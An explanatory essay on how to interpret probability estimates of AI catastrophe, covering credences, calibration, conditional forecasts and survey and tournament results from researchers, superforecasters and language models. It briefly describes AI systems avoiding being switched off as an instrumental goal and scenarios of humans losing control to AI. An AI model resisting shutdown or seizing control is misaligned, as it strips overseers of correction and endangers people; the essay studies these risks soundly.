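# How to judge and interpret low probability estimates of AI catastrophe

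## What does "a 5% chance of AI catastrophe" mean?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is AI researchers' term for a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Estimates range from far below 1% to above 90%, and many people give a figure such as 2% or 5%. For years the term was used mostly by people who build AI systems or study their dangers, but in September 2026 it became general news.

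On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Both posts appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Coxon reached more than 100 million people overnight. The mathematician Tim Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says he abandoned a half-written essay because the subject had suddenly become "a hot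 topic".

Hubinger's number was roughly in line with older estimates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave 5%. The audience, however, had changed. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% p(doom) inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but most people hear it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. Hubinger's figure is a different kind of probability from an aircraft engineer's because it cannot rest on tests and crash records.

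### A probability for something that happens once

Most familiar probabilities are frequencies. An insurer, for example, divides the number of drivers of a certain age who crash in a year by the total number of drivers that age. The set of past cases used in such a count is called the reference class, and AI catastrophe has no obvious one. Some theorists have concluded that one-off events have no probability. Richard von Mises, for instance, held that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when applied to a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes problems with this strict view. If probability is simply the observed frequency, a coin tossed exactly once had a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however it was weighted, and nobody could call a particular election close to even.

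The number is usually treated as a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, written from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. *The Dutch Book Arguments* (Pettigrew 2020) gives the example of being 20% confident that you switched off the gas before leaving home. P(doom) is a credence about AI. It depends on what the speaker knows, so two people can hold different values without either having misread a measurement. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) objects that such a figure is not a statistic but "a hunch with a percent sign". She is right that nobody has measured anything, but the same is true of every credence about a one-off event, including a juror's or a general's, and some of those rest on much better reasons than others.

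Philosophers have long used betting to define such percentages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Bruno de Finetti, defines a person's credence in an event as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A credence of 5% means five cents for a one-dollar ticket, or odds of 19 to 1 against. Because a dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich, a refined version of the definition measures the prize by its value to the person instead of in money. And because people enjoy or dislike gambling for its own sake, it uses the price she regards as fair, whether or not she would ever place the bet.

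Betting prices also show why credences have to be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives 3% to human extinction by 2100 and 4% to a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, yet only 5% to "one or the other". Assume that bets can be settled even after extinction, and that each ticket pays a dollar if its outcome happens. A bookmaker sells her tickets on the first two outcomes for three and four cents, and buys from her a ticket on "one or the other" for five cents. If either disaster happens, she wins a dollar on one ticket and owes a dollar on the ticket she sold; if neither happens, no ticket pays. She loses two cents in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call credences coherent when they obey the laws of probability, which rules out a Dutch book. She could refuse to bet, but she would still value the same prospect at five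 cents under one description and seven under another.

For a person's AI forecasts to be coherent, her credences in a set of scenarios must add up to 100% if exactly one of them will happen. Even the most likely scenario may have less than a 50% chance. If her credences are 40%, 35% and 25%, for example, the leading scenario probably won't happen. A claim also cannot be more likely than a broader claim that it implies. In Pettigrew's example, sea level cannot be more likely to rise by over two metres than by over one. Similarly, extinction by 2036 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100.

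Still, coherence rules out very little, since a person can be coherent with a p(doom) of 0.001% or 99%. Credences also have to be connected to the world. For ordinary forecasts, that connection is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on 200 separate days, it should rain on about ten of them. Rain on any single day doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts together.

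Calibration is also an incomplete test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 50% for all ten is perfectly calibrated. Another who said 60% for the five that happened and 40% for the five that did not was closer to the truth every time but is worse calibrated.

### Why extinction escapes these checks

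During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the bet as a case where the event would destroy the value of the prize. The price of a bet reflects the chance that the event happens and the winner gets paid, and after extinction nobody could be paid. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should therefore pay nothing for such a bet, as should someone who puts it at 0.1%. If these bets were traded, the market price would be near zero whatever the traders believed.

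A 5% estimate still means that a person is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from a bag of 100 balls, five of them red. But while a bookmaker can take money from people who misstate their beliefs about horses, nobody can do that to people who overstate or understate their p(doom).

Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work well here either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert forecasts testable by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. His work led to research that identified "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. But as Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)*, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. If the forecast comes true, nobody will be left to score it. If the deadline passes safely,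 that is only slight evidence in favour of a forecaster who said 2% over one who said 20%, because they gave survival probabilities of 98% and 80%, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. Survivors will always find that the lowest estimate scored best, but this doesn't prove that it was the most reasonable.

One partial remedy is to forecast smaller disasters. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of harms ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives lost to the death of 10% of the world's population. People can score the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. But a good record on those may not imply accuracy about extinction, since the largest disasters may have different causes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who called 10% "not unreasonable", added that nobody really knows how to give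 a sensible estimate. Some critics go further and argue that nobody should offer a single figure, because the subject is one of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

### What happens, by when, and if what?

Even people willing to give a number often give it for different events. The statements that circulated in September 2026 differed on what would happen and how soon. The table adds Hinton's figure, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported it, and an earlier figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that journalists repeated that week.

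| Speaker | Outcome | Deadline | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | end of the decade | none | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | above 10% | Axios |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | next few years | none | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | human extinction | none | 10% | Semafor |
| Dario Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | none | 25% | Axios |

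What the 5% means depends first on which outcome it covers. Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. The campaign group PauseAI, which collects such figures in its *List of p(doom) values*, uses "doom" much more broadly, to include social collapse after a cyberattack or the death of a large part of the population from an AI-designed weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls risks catastrophic when harm reaches roughly 10% of the world's population but civilisation can recover, and existential when civilisation can never recover. An existential catastrophe, then, is either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, which people might physically survive. The choice of outcome changes the estimate a good deal. In one study cited by PauseAI, the same group of domain experts gave 3% for existential risk from AI and 12%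 for an AI catastrophe.

An estimate's deadline is easily lost when other people repeat it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly, but a few lines later says he predicted a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would compound to about 54% by 2100, and 5% by 2100 would mean only about 0.7% over the next ten years. This arithmetic isn't a sound way to convert one person's estimate into another's, because most of these people describe a danger that comes with a particular technology and would be concentrated around its arrival. But it shows how much the meaning of "5%" depends on its deadline. The ">" in Hubinger's ">10%" matters too, because 11% and 60% would both satisfy it.

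The condition is what people most often leave unsaid. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues for dropping the term altogether, partly because it can mean the chance that AI kills us within some period or the chance that we die *if* somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work) or superintelligence (AI far beyond them). An estimate of the first sort is unconditional. It has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds the dangerous system in time. An estimate of the second sort is conditional and takes the building of the system for granted. The two are linked by a sum:

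P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(catastrophe otherwise) × P(no superintelligence)

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, and sees no risk from AI without it. Her unconditional estimate is 10% × 50% + 0% × 50%, or 5%. She could truthfully tell an interviewer either "10%" or "5%". If she also saw a 2% risk from people misusing weaker systems in futures without superintelligence, her total would rise to 6%.

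The same 5% can also come from quite different beliefs. In each row below the risk without superintelligence is again nil.

| Chance of superintelligence by the deadline | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Unconditional estimate | Estimate once its arrival is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

A person's p(doom) may jump without any change in how dangerous she thinks superintelligence would be. If her estimate is 5% because she thinks superintelligence would be fatal but is far off, she has good reason to raise it when she hears news of rapid progress in AI. Someone whose 5% already takes superintelligence for granted has no reason to raise it on the same news.

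Forecasts can also be conditional on human behaviour. Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote that if humanity builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This warning doesn't include an estimate of how likely he thinks humanity is to build it that way, so a reader who quotes it as an unconditional forecast misrepresents it.

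A probability estimate may or may not take other people's judgement into account. A person's own-model estimate is the probability she reaches from her own arguments alone. Her all-things-considered estimate also accounts for what other informed people think and the chance that she has reasoned badly. Someone whose own arguments point to 20% might settle on 8% after learning that colleagues she respects say 2%. She could report either 20% or 8% in good faith, and interviewers seldom ask which kind of estimate she is giving.

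This matters most when someone pools many people's estimates into one probability, for example by averaging them or by averaging their odds on a log scale. Pooling works only if everyone has answered the same question. The average of Hubinger's figure for extinction by 2036 and Amodei's for things going "really, really badly" would not refer to a definite outcome or date.

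## What numbers have experts, forecasters and AI models given?

The people who made public statements in September 2026 each chose which question to answer. In surveys and forecasting tournaments, many people answer an identically worded question, which makes their answers easier to compare. Typical estimates from the main surveys and tournaments since 2022 have ranged from 0.38% to 25%, partly because the events in question and the participants differed.

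### AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. A random subset of 1,321 respondents gave the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. They disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

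Two other random groups answered variants of the question. When 655 researchers considered only the next 100 years, the median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Another 661 estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. But losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but randomly chosen groups should hold similar views. The same thing happened in the 2022 round of the survey, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

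The jump in the median from 5% to 10% also makes the difference between the groups look bigger than it was. In the group with the broad question, 47% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the loss-of-control group. Because answers cluster at round numbers, that difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

Nearly all the researchers also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming such machines will exist. "Extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Assuming that the machines arrive should raise the estimated risk, or at least not lower it, yet this mean is well below 16.2%. Respondents may have given disaster a lower probability because they also had to assign some to good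 and neutral outcomes. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%.

Wording can have much larger effects. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version of the survey, cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower answers. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Those who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher estimates, the opposite of what one would expect if high answers came only from inexperience with small probabilities. But nobody has repeated the experiment on AI researchers, so the size of the effect among them is unknown.

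The median answer to the broad question was also 5% in the 2022 round, when 149 researchers answered it. That round is the source of the 5% that journalists repeated in September 2026. Between the two rounds, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The broad question has no deadline, so this shift needn't have changed the answers to it.

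Opinion may have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, and a preference for slowing down can't be turned into a probability, but the new survey is a reason not to treat the 2023 estimates as current.

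### Why the mean is three times the median

If eleven researchers answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 70%, the median would be the sixth answer, 5%, and the mean would be 16.2%. These answers are invented, but they have the same median and mean as the real survey.

The two most worried people contribute 120 of the 178 points, about two-thirds of the mean. Nobody can answer below 0%, so an answer can be at most five points below the median but up to 95 points above it. Statisticians call such a set of answers skewed. If the person at 70% moved to 100%, the mean would rise to 18.9% and the median would not change.

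The median describes a typical respondent and ignores how far the others are from her. It would still be 5% if everyone above it were certain of catastrophe. The mean is the probability you would hold, on average, if you adopted the view of a randomly chosen respondent. A worried minority can raise it substantially, but it barely changes if a sceptic says one in a million instead of one in a thousand. Other ways of pooling the answers give other results. A reader who sees only "the average expert" should find out which average it is, especially before comparing two groups.

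### Forecasters against experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts. The institute paid participants for writing persuasive explanations of their forecasts. Because the accuracy of forecasts about 2100 couldn't be rewarded for decades, it also paid them for predicting other participants' forecasts.

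Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. The results for the AI questions cover 88 superforecasters, slightly more than the headline number, and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
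| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction. A future in which billions of people live permanently under machine control would not count, although it would be an existential catastrophe. Part of the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the researchers' 5% therefore comes from their different definitions.

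Superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question, so the gap between them is real, but its size is less certain. Grace and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. These intervals show how much each median might have varied with a different draw of participants. The AI experts' median of 3% is a rough figure because it comes from only 29 people.

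Some of the disagreement was about when advanced AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. This assumption raised the median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who took part, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. For extinction by 2200, the medians under the same assumption were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' for 2100 without the assumption, but only a little more than twice as high for 2200 with it. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate reflects their doubts that artificial general intelligence will arrive in time, as well as their view of how dangerous it would be.

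Months of argument changed few participants' minds, even among the most active, and did little to bring the groups together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In a 2023 follow-up with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, described in the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the worried participants put it at 20%. The people best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of extinction than the rest, but superforecasters had an advantage in predicting those answers because many of them know one another and have often discussed forecasts.

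### The 2026 panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from the same people every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 selected experts, including people from industry and academia. Superforecasters and members of the public also give forecasts.

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel forecast the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. The experts gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports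 median expert forecasts of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years in the rapid one.

The institute also gives figures for the experts with no scenario attached, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026): 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These can be checked against the conditional ones with the sum from the previous section. If a single person held all these estimates and believed that progress would be either slow or rapid, her 2% for 2050 would have to satisfy

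2% = 5% × P(rapid) + 1% × (1 − P(rapid))

which makes P(rapid) 25%. The figures for 2030 give almost the same answer, 24%. Medians from a whole panel need not fit together like one person's beliefs, and progress could also be moderate, so this is only a rough indication. But it suggests that the low overall figure depends on the experts' doubts about rapid progress. A reader who is confident that progress will be rapid should start from 5% by 2050 instead.

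The superforecasters on the panel gave a median probability of 70% that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%. The low extinction estimates that superforecasters gave in 2022 therefore can't be explained by a general belief that AI is harmless. They seem to doubt that harm will grow from a bad accident into human extinction. Panel members disagreed about this too, and some expected warning events to bring protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of the world.

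LEAP and the 2022 tournament used almost the same definition of catastrophe, so their estimates are unusually comparable. AI experts in the tournament gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and the LEAP experts gave 2%. The estimate fell even though AI had become far more capable in those four years. A likely reason is that the institute had assembled a different and much larger group of experts for LEAP.

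### Who answers

The sample for each of these groups was selected differently. In comments under the tournament announcement, readers of the full report pointed out that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement treat existential risk as a priority. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts who were willing to spend months of spare time debating the end of the world may well have already thought it plausible.

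The selection is strongest among people who work on the problem. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. They gave human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in 2023, to 95%. The group's median was therefore five times the researchers' median, but its mean was about twice their mean.

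The summit question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause and didn't mention AI. One respondent explained that most of their probability came from consequences of new technology such as nuclear war. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another refused to count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. The 25% therefore shouldn't be reported as these people's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

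Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand is unlikely to make a career of preventing it, so a group of AI safety leaders will give high estimates whatever the true risk is. Their agreement with one another therefore adds little evidence. This doesn't prove them wrong, since they may have become worried because they studied the question closely.

Audiences can give even more extreme estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people at a Harvard University discussion, who were asked before it began nearly the same question that the researchers answered in 2023. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend a discussion of AI existential risk are also not typical.

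Grace and colleagues tried harder to avoid this by describing their survey vaguely in the invitation and offering $50 for taking part. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample can't have consisted mainly of people already deeply worried about AI. Still, 85% of the researchers never answered, and the team's checks for bias could detect only some of the ways they might differ from those who did.

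Worried and unworried experts also differ in what they know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale rather than giving probabilities, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many did not know basic AI safety terms. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew the term better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared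 with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data only weakly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Nearly a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and share the concern, and they could have produced part of the correlation. Participants' opinions barely changed after Field gave them a short passage to read. The tournament is also evidence that a simple lack of knowledge doesn't explain the scepticism, because superforecasters spent months with the experts' arguments and remained unconvinced.

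### What language models answer

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) from 33 developers the broad question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at every level of reasoning it offered. The median was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The mean was close to the median because there was no minority of very high answers to raise it. The answers of the researchers surveyed in 2023 varied five times as much.

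Kauk warns against reading this as a consensus of 241 forecasters. The models learned from human writing, which probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train models to answer in certain ways. A figure of 10%, between the researchers' median and mean, is about what one would expect from a summary of human writing. Adding the 241 answers to the human ones would largely mean counting the same opinions twice.

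Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical figure rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates but raised the upper end of the ranges they gave. Kauk considers whether some models have begun to draw on knowledge of their own abilities. The results don't establish this, since more capable models may have been trained on different texts or in different ways. Newer models gave no higher estimates than older ones, though they agreed with one another more closely. A real test would require a model trained without any published estimates.

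### Which figures can be compared

The word "catastrophe" causes the most confusion because studies define it differently. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that, if business continues as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks are more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, but they were asked about one that kills more than 800 million people. A journalist could accurately report either that experts see a large chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 or that they see almost none. Even specialists can blur the difference between outcomes. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute presents Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, which is narrower than his own wording.

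Two pairs of groups in the table below can be compared most directly. Superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions in 2022, and the language models answered the broad question from the 2023 survey of researchers. A dash means that the source gives only a median.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 5% | 16.2% |
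| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI researchers, October 2023 | the same, through human inability to control AI | none | 10% | 19.4% |
| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Hadshar | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Hadshar | 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% | – |
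| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, May to June 2026 | the same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, May to June 2026 | the same, with no scenario attached | 2050 | 2% | – |
| Summit survey | 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
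| Kauk | 241 language models, November 2026 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 10% | 10.2% |

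## If survival is the most likely outcome, is that the forecast?

The typical expert in these surveys puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% or less, and so thinks humanity will probably survive AI. It is easy to then call survival "the forecast" and ignore the remaining chance of catastrophe. An example with invented numbers shows what this leaves out.

Suppose a forecaster divides the future into nine scenarios, exactly one of which will happen. Humanity survives in four of them. The other five are the categories in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) for events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. The categories differ in who, if anyone, intended to kill. An event that fits several categories counts only in the first of them. The paper gives no probabilities for the categories, but the forecaster assigns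 2% to each.

| Scenario | Credence |
|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable and people keep it under control | 40% |
| Governments halt development before AI becomes dangerous | 25% |
| Progress stalls for technical reasons | 15% |
| An AI disaster kills many people, and the survivors restrict AI | 10% |
| AI kills almost everyone, though nobody intended to kill | 2% |
| The same, through a state that intended to kill | 2% |
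| The same, through a company or other institution | 2% |
| The same, through an individual or small group | 2% |
| The same, through the AI's own intention | 2% |

The five routes to catastrophe exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to a 10% chance of catastrophe. A reader who compares the rows one at a time could easily dismiss all five, because the leading scenario is 20 times as likely as any one of them, even though it has a 60% chance of not happening.

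Now suppose the forecaster splits survival into ninety variants at 1% each, based on which country leads in AI, which laws pass and when. She also combines the routes to catastrophe into one item at 10%. Catastrophe is now the most likely item on her list, ten times as likely as any other, although she has not changed her mind about anything.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If an outcome A consists of scenarios s₁ to sₙ that exclude one another, then

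P(A) = P(s₁) + P(s₂) + … + P(sₙ)

Splitting s₁ into two parts doesn't change this total, because the parts add up to s₁. But the highest single credence on the list can only stay the same or fall as you split scenarios, and with enough detail it falls towards zero. Which scenario is most likely therefore depends on how the list divides them, so whoever draws up the list can influence the answer. The probability of catastrophe is the same on every list, as long as the meaning of catastrophe stays the same.

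Ordinary guesses also depend on the list of options. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) imagine a student, Latif, who must choose between four law schools. Past applicants in his position went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. People asked where he will go naturally guess "Yale", but if asked whether he will go to Yale, they should guess that he won't, since the chance of that is 62%. Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade-off between being right and being specific. "Not Yale" is more likely to be true than "Yale", but it is too unspecific to be a good answer to where he will go.

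They also propose a rule that a sensible guess never includes one answer while leaving out a more likely one. By this rule, someone choosing from the nine scenarios could include a route to catastrophe only if they also included all four survival scenarios. With the ninety variants, every sensible guess would have to include catastrophe. The rule describes good guessing well enough, but it makes guesses a bad guide to how worried the guesser is.

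Teague objects in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* that a person who guesses both "Yale" and "not Yale" has contradicted herself. People often answer a large question by breaking it into smaller ones, and that method makes little sense if the answers need not agree. Whatever the right theory of guessing is, the conflict disappears when the person reports her credences, because a 38% chance of Yale is consistent with a 62% chance of somewhere else.

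### Why one scenario takes over

One good reason to concentrate on a single scenario is that plans need a working assumption. A government deciding how many teachers to train for 2040 can't prepare nine school systems. It will usually plan for the most likely future and adjust later, which is sensible if the plan is easy to change and the other futures wouldn't be ruinous. The assumption does harm when people forget they adopted it for convenience. How much a small chance of disaster should change a plan depends on the stakes as well as the probability.

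Stories are another reason, because a story can follow only one path. To illustrate a catastrophe that nobody intends, Critch and Tsimerman describe robots that win legal rights, join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and come to outnumber human voters. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. A reader who finds robot voters in the 2030s absurd may reasonably give this story almost no credence, but that is little evidence about the whole category, which includes every other way AI could kill almost everyone by accident. The stories help answer people who ask how AI could possibly cause extinction, but they are much less useful as forecasts, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true.

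People often rank a detailed claim as more probable than one of its own parts, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that they are judging which claim is the better guess, and a more specific claim can be a better guess even though it is less likely to be true.

In everyday life, people also treat very probable claims as true. The philosopher Henry Kyburg used a lottery to show that this can lead to a contradiction. The lottery is fair and has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. If it is rational to accept any claim that is more than 99% likely, then it is rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the known fact that one will. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. Kyburg's solution was to keep the separate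 beliefs but forbid people to combine them. The more common solution is that a person should believe only that each ticket is very likely to lose.

The same thing can happen with the nine scenarios. Suppose the forecaster accepts any claim she considers at least 95% likely. Each of the five routes to catastrophe has a 98% chance of not happening, so she rules out all five and concludes that there will be no catastrophe. But she gives that conclusion only a 90% chance, which is below her own standard. People who examine the proposed routes separately and find each far-fetched can make this error even if they judge every route correctly.

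*Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports a stronger version of the habit. In eight studies, people granted that the less plausible of two explanations might be true, then ignored it when they used the explanations to predict something else. *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction* (Johnson and Hill, 2017) describes a test with explicit probabilities. About 90 participants read that a foreign government had a 70% chance of raising public spending and a 30% chance of cutting it, then predicted how the US stock market would change over three months. When they read that the market was unlikely to rise in either case, they predicted an average gain of 0.33%. When they read that it was likely to rise if the government raised spending, the average was 3.57%. When it was likely to rise only if the government cut spending, the average was 0.37%, as if the 30% chance were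 zero. Proper weighting would have given about 1.75%.

The participants may have been reporting the market's single most likely value instead of an average over both possibilities, which would be a fair reading of the question. That doesn't explain the results of an earlier experiment in the same paper, in which participants estimated the probability that the market would rise. Good prospects in the less likely case raised their answers only from 28.8% to 30.3%, when their own stated beliefs implied 37.6%. Johnson and Hill point out that the shortcut of considering only the most likely case can still be sensible. Nobody can carry every possibility through a long chain of reasoning, and someone who can keep only one should keep the most likely.

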